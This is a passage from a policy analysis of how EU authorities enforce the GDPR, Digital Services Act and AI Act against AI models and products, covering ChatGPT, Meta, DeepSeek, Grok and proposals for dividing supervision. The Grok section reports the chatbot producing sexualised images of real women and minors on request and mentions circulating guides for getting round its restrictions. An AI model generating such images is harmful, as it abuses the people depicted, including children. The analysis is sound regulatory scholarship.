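OpenAI restored the service in Italy on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, a way to object to training and a question about users' age. Sun and colleagues pointed out that these changes did not extend to the model.

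In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority. The Garante kept the case about OpenAI's earlier conduct. In December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million, partly for training without an adequate legal basis and for failing to report the leak, and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It sent the file to the Irish commission in case any infringements were continuing.

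Dividing the case by date works less well for a model than for a data leak, which ends once the company fixes the bug. OpenAI could train a model before its move to Ireland and keep using it afterwards. The Italian authority could punish OpenAI for the training, while the Irish authority was responsible for the model's continued use.

The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and, according to press reports, annulled it in March 2026. If the reports are correct, three years after the block Italy had no standing decision on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

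### Meta's training on Europeans' posts

In 2024, the authorities had a chance to examine a model before Meta trained it. Meta had told European users that it would start training AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts on 26 June. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in eleven countries on 6 June. Eight days later, without a formal order, Meta agreed to pause the plan at the request of the Irish authority, its lead authority.

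On 4 September the Irish authority, which was leading the case and did not want to settle the legal questions alone, asked the Board for an opinion. Any national authority can do this on a matter of general importance. The Irish authority then waited 104 days for the other authorities, until the Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December.

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would start training on 27 May. After the Irish authority reviewed the plan, Meta improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and added measures to protect personal data. On 21 May the authority said it would monitor the training and had asked Meta for a report in October. It did not ban the training or issue a formal decision approving it.

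Two attempts in Germany to stop Meta's training then failed. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction, but the court refused on 23 May. After a preliminary review, the judges thought that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had done enough to limit the effect on users. Hamburg's data protection authority had also begun urgent proceedings, but dropped them in favour of a joint European assessment. Meta started training as planned.

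The authorities obtained better safeguards and an eleven-month delay. But Ireland never sent them a draft decision, so they had nothing to object to under the one-stop-shop. In its annual report for 2025, the Data Protection Commission says it kept supervising the training of generative models, in close cooperation with the other authorities. A user who objects now can keep future posts out of the training data, but removing one person's posts from a finished model is very hard.

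### Opinion 28/2024 on unlawful training

Ireland asked the Board, among other things, whether unlawful training makes the later use of a model unlawful too. The answer matters for any company that builds on a model made by someone else.

The Board first considered whether a model contains personal data. A model stores parameters rather than posts, but it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, either directly or by asking it questions, with any means they are reasonably likely to use. Authorities must decide this case by case. The Board then distinguished three situations.

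| Situation | Effect of unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The developer uses its own model, which still contains personal data | Depends on the case, including whether training and use have separate purposes |
| Another company uses the model, which still contains personal data | That company must have made an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it | The unlawful training does not affect later use, though the GDPR still applies to any new personal data |

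The Portuguese firm with the hiring tool would be in the second situation, unless the American company's model is anonymous. It would have to consider where the training data came from and whether an authority or court had found the training unlawful. This check must be more thorough when the risk to the people whose data it uses is greater. If the Irish authority ruled against the American company, the Portuguese, Italian and Polish firms that use the model could hardly ignore the ruling.

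This is the closest thing in EU law to a rule for passing responsibility from a model to an application, but it applies only to personal data that the developer used unlawfully. A model can learn from lawfully collected text to mark down applicants for career breaks, and the opinion does not help those applicants. A small firm can also check little if its supplier does not disclose the training data.

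Under the opinion, authorities can order a developer to delete the data it used unlawfully or, if that is impossible and deleting the model is proportionate, to delete the model. The same authority can therefore deal with both the training and the product under the GDPR, whereas the AI Act assigns them to different authorities when unrelated companies are involved.

The opinion does not bind companies or courts. If a national authority disregards it, the others can take the matter to the Board, which can issue a binding decision.

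### DeepSeek and companies with no office in the EU

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot became popular within days. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected, whether they used the data for training and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

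Again there was no lead authority, so Italy could act at once. But its order applied only in Italy, and the authorities in Ireland, France and Belgium made their own inquiries. In February 2025 the Board extended the work of its ChatGPT task force to other AI cases, which helped the authorities coordinate but did not give them a common decision.

Authorities also struggle to enforce orders against a company that has no European office and denies that the law applies to it. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection authority asked DeepSeek to either stop unlawfully transferring German users' data to China or withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, the authority reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Both companies have European offices and must consider such reports, but they decide themselves whether to remove an app.

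The complaints concerned the chatbot service, not the model. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so a company in Milan can run one on its own computers without sending any data to China. The Italian order did not cover such uses, which was appropriate for a problem with data transfers. If the flaw had been in the model, the order would have protected people from DeepSeek's chatbot but not from other companies' products built with the same model.

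### Grok's images of real people

Grok is the name of both a group of models made by Elon Musk's company xAI and the chatbot that runs on them. The chatbot is part of the social network X, which belongs to the same corporate group. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it produce a sexualised version. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026), published on 7 January, describes such images of well-known women and of minors.

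The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, with a link to the same group.

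The model and the product both contributed. The model could produce such images, and X supplied photographs and a place to publish the results. Vergnolle also mentions an accusation that xAI trained its model on child sexual abuse material, which would make the training data part of the cause. On the product side, she cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

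X responded by limiting the image tool to paying subscribers, then announced further restrictions under pressure from European regulators. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*, a Commission official said in January that the measures had not been convincing. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that a Wired investigation had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's own website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly.

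### Who investigated what

Before the scandal, on 19 September 2025, the Commission sent X a request for information about Grok, partly about antisemitic posts by the chatbot, according to the South African news site IT-Online. On 8 January 2026, the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. It opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk assessment beforehand.

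Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, helped the Commission prepare the case, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. X's European headquarters are in Dublin, so the Irish regulator supervises the company's remaining duties under the same law.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) notified X of its own inquiry on 16 February, three weeks after the European Commission opened one, and announced the decision the next day. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes deputy commissioner Graham Doyle as saying that the authority was acting as lead authority for the whole European Economic Area and had been in contact with X since the first media reports. According to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission investigates X over ‘nudification’ of images via Grok* (2026), the inquiry covers whether X processed personal data lawfully, built privacy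 into the design, and carried out the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

The Irish authority was already examining the models. In August 2024, it went to the Irish High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and on 8 August X gave the court an undertaking to stop using certain data. X made that commitment permanent on 4 September, the day the authority asked the Board for its opinion. In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into the lawfulness and transparency of training Grok models on public posts. It therefore has separate cases against the same company about the training data and the images.

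Other cases arose under national criminal and civil law. Paris prosecutors extended their existing investigation of X to the deepfakes and searched the company's French offices in February 2026. In March, Le Monde reported, in an article that Vergnolle cites, that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Also in March, according to press reports, an Amsterdam court ruled in a case brought by a Dutch organisation against online abuse. It ordered xAI and X to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day.

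| Authority or court | Law | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, inquiry of 2025 | GDPR | Could X lawfully use public posts to train the models? |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, inquiry of 2026 | GDPR | Could X lawfully process people's data to create and publish the images? |
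| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Did the company or its managers commit crimes? |
| Amsterdam court | Dutch civil law | Should Grok's makers have to stop at once? |

Each authority applied a different law, so none had to wait for another. Irish Legal News' *New DPC investigation into Grok deepfake scandal* describes the Irish inquiry as separate from the Commission's case, but both cover what X assessed before it released the image tool. The Data Protection Commission's annual report records that the two Irish regulators signed a cooperation agreement in late 2025, which may help them coordinate.

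The three administrative inquiries concern the platform's risks and the use of personal data, which are X's responsibility. None is directly about whether xAI made the model safe enough.

Vergnolle described the Commission's investigation as still undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it opened. In July, the Commission approved a plan for X to correct breaches of the Digital Services Act, as reported in MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). However, that plan appears to concern the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million over deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data.

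The case against X may not be hard to prove. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could argue that Grok is a separate service, since it comes in three variants. But Vergnolle concludes from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

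### The ban on non-consensual intimate images

The AI Act had no rule aimed at such tools when the scandal broke. The 2026 amendment added two bans, which took effect on 2 December. The first covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including fully synthetic images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

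Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, a company may not sell or provide an AI system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not sell or provide a system with a different purpose if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without major technical changes and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. An image generator may therefore remain on sale even if someone occasionally gets round its filters.

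Grok's output in January would clearly have met the first half of the second test, because so many people obtained the images with simple instructions. A case about Grok today would depend on the safeguards that X and xAI have added since. Under the recitals, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to circumvent them, so a provider's failure to respond to publicly available circumvention guides would count against it. The old images on Grok's website are weaker evidence, because the ban concerns what a system can generate now.

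A deployer breaks the rules only if it uses a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional activities. A teenager who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude therefore does not breach the Act, but may well be committing a crime under national law.

The ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or edits that leave a person no more exposed than before, such as a change of background. Medical uses are also allowed under certain conditions. The Commission has published draft guidelines on these rules and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

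### Who enforces the ban against Grok and similar apps

The AI Office enforces the ban against Grok on X both because Grok is part of a very large online platform and because one corporate group developed both the chatbot and its model. The second reason also applies to Grok's own website and app, even if they are not legally part of the platform.

If an unrelated German firm paid for access to the Grok model and sold an app that undresses people in photographs, national authorities would enforce the ban against that firm, each in its own market. The AI Office would probably not take over even if the firm distributed the app through Apple's or Google's app store. Both stores are very large platforms, but offering an app for download hardly makes it part of the store.

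| Product | Who enforces the ban against its provider |
|---|---|
| Grok inside X | AI Office |
| Grok's own website or app | AI Office |
| Unrelated firm's image app built on the Grok model | National authorities |
| The same app built into X | AI Office |
| Unrelated firm's app built on a downloaded open-weight model | National authorities |

National authorities supervise the Act's bans for independent apps, but the AI Office has exclusive competence over products like Grok. Koever (2026) overlooks this exception in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writing that national authorities, not the Commission, supervise the bans. The European Commission names both levels of supervision and has opened an online complaints tool for systems that the AI Office supervises. A victim may not know which authority supervises an app, since its maker does not have to tell the public which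 model it uses.

The ban applies to AI systems, so xAI would not breach it merely by supplying the model to the German firm. But some safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, are easiest for the model's developer to apply. A national authority could require the German firm to add filters or stop selling its app, but it could not order xAI to retrain the model. Koever adds that anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model is responsible for the resulting system.

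Germany gave the job of enforcing the ban to its Federal Network Agency, which Koever reports has received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. Some other countries are not ready to enforce it. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. Belgium plans to use its telecommunications regulator, but its parliament has not yet passed the necessary law or scheduled a vote on it. A Belgian victim of an independent app may therefore have no national authority with the power to act, whereas a Belgian victim of Grok on X can turn to the AI Office.

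NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, though the ban was only a day old and it was too early to judge its effect. The Commission is also using the Digital Services Act to target the ways people find these tools, and on 2 December it sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta.

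The AI Office has authority over Grok itself but may have trouble using what the Commission already knows. It is meant to start from X's own risk assessment, which did not cover Grok, and under the recitals it needs X's consent to use the evidence gathered since January in the Digital Services Act case. The AI Office must also take account of any final penalties for the same conduct under other laws, so that the total penalty stays proportionate.

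Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not fully enforced its existing rules. Her argument is strong for Grok on X, because the Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce these risks. It is much weaker for independent apps, whose makers do not run very large platforms. The ban gives national authorities a clear rule to enforce against those companies, if the authorities have been set up.

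### How long each case took

The times in the table run from the event in the second column. A "binding measure" means an order or court undertaking that restricts what the company may do, so the Commission's order to preserve documents counts only as a first action. The times for Grok's images are approximate because the practice became widespread over several days.

| Case | Starting point | First action | First binding measure | Final decision |
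|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 10 days | 10 days | About 19 months; reportedly annulled in March 2026 |
| Meta's training | Complaints by noyb, 6 June 2024 | 8 days | None; Meta paused voluntarily | None; Ireland let the training go ahead after 11 months |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | 8 days | 10 days | None known |
| Grok's training on X posts | Users notice the setting, late July 2024 | About 2 weeks | About 2 weeks, when X gave its undertaking to the Irish High Court | None known; Irish inquiry opened in April 2025 |
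| Grok's images | Images spread on X, late December 2025 | About 2 weeks | About 3 months, from the Amsterdam court | None from the Commission by 3 December 2026; none known from Ireland |

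## How far the GDPR experience applies to the AI Act

The GDPR's record suggests that cases about faulty AI models could take years. As an argument, this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Under the GDPR, cross-border cases stalled because the authorities closest to the harm had to wait for another authority to act.
2. The AI Act makes national authorities depend on the AI Office in the same way when the fault lies in a model.
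3. Cases about faulty models should therefore stall too.

Scholars have made similar predictions, though they disagree about where the weakness lies. In *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, a Stanford Law School student paper, Zhou (2025) expects the GDPR's inconsistent and inefficient enforcement to recur because both laws rely heavily on national authorities. Zhou thinks the AI Office's central role over models may help. If so, cases about AI models should go better than GDPR cases. Gardhouse and colleagues are more worried about how work is divided between the AI Office and national authorities, which they think could delay action against AI agents. If they are right, cases about models may go no better than GDPR cases.

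### Did waiting for another authority cause the delays?

The GDPR evidence supports the first premise only in part. Three-quarters of the 984 days in the WhatsApp inquiry passed before the other authorities saw a draft, and purely Irish inquiries took at least as long as cross-border ones. The main cause of delay was therefore the lead authority's own investigation, not the procedure for sharing the case. The one-stop-shop made people in other countries wait for that investigation too. Tech Policy Press' *The enforcement dilemmas in Europe's digital rulebook* fairly calls this a bottleneck.

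The GDPR's record shows that when many authorities depend on one, its delays hold up all of them, but not that every shared system will be slow. Whether similar delays occur under the AI Act depends on how fast the AI Office works and how much national authorities can do without it.

### How much national authorities depend on the AI Office

In the hiring case, the Spanish authority needs the AI Office for facts about the American model and for any action against the company that made it. It cannot set the Office's priorities or force it to open a case. The duty to help is also unequal where the AI Office supervises a system. Under the amended Article 75 (EUR-Lex), national authorities must "cooperate actively" with the Office and give it the assistance it needs, including with inspections. They can require the Office to answer a request but not to investigate.

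However, the dependence is narrower than under the GDPR. The Spanish authority can act against the Portuguese tool in Spain without waiting for the AI Office, whereas a non-lead data protection authority can usually impose only provisional measures for three months and normally has to show that the matter is urgent. The AI Act also set deadlines for some steps from the start, such as objections to a national ban, although neither law originally limited how long an investigation could take.

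This advantage disappears if the American company makes both the model and the tool. A national authority can then do less under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, Norway was able to ban Meta's behavioural advertising for three months while Ireland was still assessing it. Articles 75 to 75d of the AI Act give Spain no similar emergency power over a provider that the AI Office supervises.

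### Disputes over competence

Companies gain time whenever authorities or courts have to settle which authority is competent. In the Belgian Facebook case, this took at least two years. The AI Act raises new questions of competence, such as whether two companies form one undertaking or whether a tool is "integrated" into a platform.

The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than the 10^25 operations to train it that trigger the legal presumption. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) expect providers of such models to contest the decision in court, and warn that those "with deep pockets" could do so to delay the stricter duties. They point to Zalando and Amazon, which challenged their designation as very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

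The results of those two cases are less worrying than the prediction. The EU's General Court ruled against both companies in 2025, more than two years after the Commission designated them. The companies still had to comply with most of their duties in the meantime, because a lawsuit delays a duty only if a court suspends it.

Companies that challenge the AI Office's fines will also go straight to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fines. This avoids the parallel Irish and European proceedings that held up the WhatsApp case, but it doesn't guarantee a quick result. In the Google Shopping case, more than seven years passed between the Commission's decision and the final dismissal of Google's appeal (Zenner and Koomen, 2026, *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*).

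### Uneven national resources

National authorities are likely to differ as much under the AI Act as they do under the GDPR. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of how governments chose their authorities, found most member states behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. Authorities that do exist may be short of money. *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, from the Blavatnik School of Government, gives Poland's new regulator as an example of ambitious plans conflicting with tight budgets, and predicts that other countries will face the same problem.

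Understaffing will have different effects under the AI Act, though. A staff shortage at the Irish data protection authority delays GDPR cases across Europe. If the Polish AI authority lacks specialists, applicants in Poland suffer most, while the Spanish authority can still act in its own market. Weak national authorities should therefore lead to uneven protection more often than to Europe-wide delays. A staff shortage in the AI Office would come closer to the Irish problem.

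### No right to object

When the AI Office decides a case, the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's objections and binding decisions by the European Data Protection Board. The Office must consult national authorities "where appropriate", but none of them can block or change its decision. The AI Board only advises and coordinates, as Marcelin notes.

The Commission settles disputes between national authorities over a ban, but a country that disagrees with the Commission has to go to the Court of Justice.

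This arrangement saves time. In the WhatsApp case, the objections, the Board's decision and the final Irish decision took 239 days, about a quarter of the total. But that process also raised the fine from at most €50 million to €225 million. Zhou cites the later dispute over Meta's advertising as an example of inconsistent enforcement, because the Irish authority accepted an argument that other authorities rejected. It is equally an example of the other authorities correcting a lenient draft. If the AI Office decides that a biased model complies with the Act, the authorities that have met the rejected applicants will have no comparable way to correct that decision.

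### The Commission's other interests

Many critics of GDPR enforcement suspected that Ireland had too much to lose from upsetting the companies based there. The Commission has no such stake in one country's jobs and tax revenue, so the same concern should not arise under the AI Act. But it has other interests that a data protection authority lacks, because it also proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements.

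*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Office is part of a Commission department and has no legal independence, although it has some discretion in practice. The GDPR, by contrast, requires data protection authorities to be independent. Zenner and Koomen say that no equivalent requirement applies to the Commission, which is a slight overstatement, since the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But the same commissioners approve fines and negotiate with Washington, and nothing in the treaties separates the two roles.

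The best evidence that this matters comes from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. According to Zenner and Koomen, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after the United States threatened tariffs. They also write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally intervened to delay a fine over Google Search that officials had prepared. The Italian research institute IAI (2026) also describes a prepared fine that the Commission had not issued by mid-May, and cites reports that the commissioners intervened in response to American pressure.

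Neither source shows that political pressure stops enforcement altogether. IAI notes that the Commission announced its decisions against Apple and Meta on 23 April 2025, three months into President Trump's second term. The Commission also fined X that December. Pressure on the Commission is likely to vary with the target. A dispute over a leading American developer's most advanced model could become a trade issue, but a dispute over how a model ranks job applicants with career breaks is unlikely to draw much diplomatic attention. The greater danger in the hiring case is that the AI Office gives it low priority.

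### How fast the Commission is under the Digital Services Act

*Is Centralised General Data Protection Regulation Enforcement a Constitutional Necessity?* (Brito Bastos and Pałka, 2023) proposed central enforcement for GDPR cases of "common European concern". No national authority leads the Commission's cases against the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, so those cases give some idea of how fast central enforcement might be.

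The table shows how long some of its cases took from the opening of formal proceedings. The dates for AliExpress come from the European Commission's list of enforcement actions and from Stan (2026), *AliExpress fine*. The start date for the case against X comes from EUbusiness. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) covers the case about reporting illegal content, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers the one about scam adverts.

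| Case | Proceedings opened | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | Binding commitment to withdraw the scheme, August 2024 | 105 days |
| X's design, advertising records and data access | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Just under 2 years |
| Illegal products on AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | €550 million fine, 20 July 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
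| Meta's tools for reporting illegal content | 30 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 30 November 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | 2 years 7 months, with no final decision |

Ireland took two years and eight months to decide the WhatsApp case and three years and seven months to decide TikTok's. Central supervision was therefore somewhat faster in these cases, but the AliExpress decision took only four months less than WhatsApp's, and the Meta case about scam adverts will take longer than WhatsApp's did. These few large cases cover different subjects, so they can't establish an average, but they do show that central supervision alone isn't enough to make big investigations quick.

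The exception is TikTok, which gave up its rewards scheme instead of contesting the case. Cooperation doesn't always lead to a quick outcome, since Meta also offered commitments and its case still took more than two and a half years. TikTok's scheme was new and easy to withdraw, whereas Meta had to redesign tools that people use across two large platforms.

Remedies also take time after a decision. Meta has four months to make its changes. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026, some time after fining the online marketplace Temu, the Commission accepted the company's plan to deal with illegal goods, and that Temu has another four months to produce an interim assessment.

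Officials and outside observers have judged this record differently. Answering a *Parliamentary question* for the Commission, Virkkunen (2025) wrote that it had taken "swift and decisive action". The first fine under the DSA came in December 2025, two years after the first case opened. In *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, published nine days before that fine, Jóźwiak (2025) examined how the Commission had enforced the duty to manage systemic risks and judged that major enforcement was still to come. The later fines on Temu and AliExpress over illegal goods are closer to the enforcement she had in mind.

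Staffing may explain part of the delay. Euronews (2025) reported that in 2024 the Commission sent platforms about 100 requests for information, opened nine formal proceedings and hired 51 people for this work. That is almost as many as the 53 extra staff the Commission estimated it would need for its proposed role over AI systems. Platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision, which gives the Commission steadier funding than it has for the AI Act, but Meta, TikTok and Google brought five court cases over the fee. Meta and TikTok won theirs in September 2025 because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act to set out how it calculated the fee.

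The Digital Services Act is a better guide to how quickly the AI Office is likely to act than to the problem of divided supervision. When the Commission investigates AliExpress, it can examine the shop, its recommendations and its moderation together. In the hiring case, by contrast, the AI Office can examine the American model but has no power over the Portuguese tool.

### Supervision shared between the European Central Bank and national authorities

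Banking supervision is closer to the AI Act's mix of central and national authorities, and at least one reform proposal uses it as a model, according to Zenner and Koomen. Since November 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks, now about 110. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller ones.

In the year before the ECB took over supervision, it and the national authorities jointly examined 130 banks and found that 25 were short of capital, by a total of €25 billion. That is a lot of work for one year, but it was a planned review, not a disputed investigation. There is also no comparable set of earlier national cases, so the review cannot show that central supervision was faster.

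Its design does avoid several of the AI Act's problems. Joint teams from the ECB and national authorities supervise each large bank, so national and ECB staff see the same files. National supervisors also vote on the board that drafts the ECB's decisions. If a national authority supervises a smaller bank poorly, the ECB can take over, whereas the AI Office cannot take over supervision of the Portuguese tool from an authority that neglects it. The ECB is also independent of governments by treaty and collects more than €600 million a year in fees from banks.

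Even so, the system had a gap between two kinds of supervision. The ECB supervised the financial soundness of large banks, while national authorities were responsible for preventing money laundering. Latvia's ABLV Bank came under both. The Latvian authority fined it about €3 million in 2016 over its controls against money laundering. On 13 February 2018, the US Treasury accused the bank of making money laundering a central part of its business and proposed to cut it off from the American financial system. Customers withdrew their money, and on 23 February the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail.

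The ECB acted very quickly once the bank was running out of cash, a problem within its remit. It had no power to investigate the money laundering that caused the crisis, and the decisive action against the laundering came from another continent. The EU has since created a central anti-money-laundering authority, which is due to start supervising the riskiest institutions directly in 2028.

Responsibility is similarly divided in the hiring case. The AI Office could act within weeks if the American company's model helped someone mount a cyberattack, but still do nothing about biased shortlists, because national authorities mainly handle discrimination in hiring tools.

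## Proposals for closing the gaps

If a single authority supervised both the model and the tool, responsibility in the hiring case would no longer be divided. Reformers have also suggested closer cooperation between authorities, stronger national powers and easier claims for compensation. Each proposal would close a different kind of gap, and some need no new law.

### Giving the AI Office more products

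In November 2025, the Commission proposed a partial solution, which was to make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider had also developed the model. Parliament and the Council then each changed the proposal differently. The table relies partly on a comparison of their positions that the law firm A&O Shearman made in April 2026, after negotiations had begun.

| | Commission | Council | Parliament | Final law |
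|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate link between model and system | Same provider | Same undertaking | Same group of undertakings | Same undertaking |
| Systems left to national authorities | Regulated products | Also critical infrastructure, police, borders, finance and courts | Mainly regulated products and critical infrastructure | Close to the Council's list |
| Explicit duty to coordinate with data protection authorities | No | No | Yes | Not in Article 75 |

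The governments' list grew during the talks. In February, the Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) added only critical infrastructure to the Commission's exception. Parliament approved the final deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

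Governments argued for national control where specialised supervisors already existed, but some were not ready to supervise AI. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains remarks from 21 member states. Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to give countries more time to set up their supervisors, or to delay legal action against those that were late. Ireland also wanted the Act to define "financial institution".

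Nobody seems to have compared the plan with alternatives. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the Commission called its amendments technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment. That is hard to accept for a change of supervisor, which the Commission could have compared with joint teams, for example, or with a power for the AI Office to take over neglected cases.

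The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported central supervision in their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), but warned that national authorities might be unable to start a case if the AI Office had not acted or did not want to. The final law partly addresses this by giving the Office four months to respond to a national request, though the Office can still refuse. The Council's February draft did not include this procedure.

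None of these versions would have covered the Portuguese firm's hiring tool. To cover it, lawmakers would have to put the AI Office in charge of every system built on a general-purpose model. The same officials could then examine the American model and the Portuguese, Italian and Polish tools together, even if one of those countries had no working authority. This would close gaps in competence and information, but it would not add duties that the law lacks. If the Office were too busy to act, no other authority could step in.

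The number of products is the main obstacle. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that more than 18,000 organisations were using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023. The 53 extra posts that the Commission estimates for its own, much narrower role would mean one post for about every 340 of these organisations. Many of them are outside Europe or sell no AI products, but the figure covers only one company's service and is three years old.

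Giving the AI Office the power to take over individual cases would be more practical. The European Central Bank already has this power over smaller banks. The AI Office could leave most hiring tools to national authorities and step in when several tools appear to share a flaw or a national authority neglects a serious complaint.

### A separate EU agency

An agency outside the Commission would address the risk that trade talks or other political interests delay an enforcement case. Parliament's 2023 negotiating position on the AI Act would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, though its main role would have been to coordinate national authorities.

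EU case law constrains the powers that lawmakers could give an AI agency. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice has limited the discretion that EU institutions can delegate to other bodies. But in 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities markets agency to restrict short selling, because the law set clear conditions. That agency also supervises credit rating agencies and can fine them. Lawmakers could probably give an AI agency similar powers if they defined them closely.

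The practical drawback may matter more. The Commission would still enforce the Digital Services Act, so a case like Grok's would involve both the Commission and the agency instead of two teams within the Commission. Supporters can reply that those teams already face limits on sharing evidence. The rejected job applicants, though, would benefit more from additional staff than from the agency's independence, because their case is more likely to suffer from low priority than from political pressure.

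### Joint teams and shared records

Some information gaps could close without any change in who supervises what. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lets the AI Office recruit national investigators and ask national authorities to carry out inspections on its behalf, but only for systems the Office supervises. A standing team for widely used models could bring together the AI Office and the authorities investigating products built on them.

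In the hiring case, the Spanish members could contribute their paired applications, the Portuguese members could inspect the firm, and the AI Office could question the American company. One shared test should take less work than three separate ones, even though a small authority might object that it cannot spare anyone. Each authority could still decide its own case.

The Council's February draft would also have required the Commission to adopt rules on how the AI Office and national authorities consult each other and exchange information. The final law drops this requirement. The implementing acts it provides for in this area cover companies' access to files, the disclosure of information and limitation periods.

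A shared incident record would help authorities recognise that they have the same problem. Each entry would give the product, the harm, the country, and the name and version of the underlying model. Three reports of tools marking down applicants for career breaks could then be traced to one American model. The firms providing the tools should be able to name the model, because the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to describe any pre-trained systems its provider used. Some firms may not know the exact version if their supplier changes it without notice, but even the supplier's name and the date would narrow the search.

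The EU's public database of high-risk systems could hold the same link. The Commission proposed ending registration for products in high-risk areas that their providers consider exempt, such as a tool that only summarises job applications. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would make the exemption easier to misuse, while saving at most 1,485 companies about €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. Lawmakers kept registration but shortened the form.

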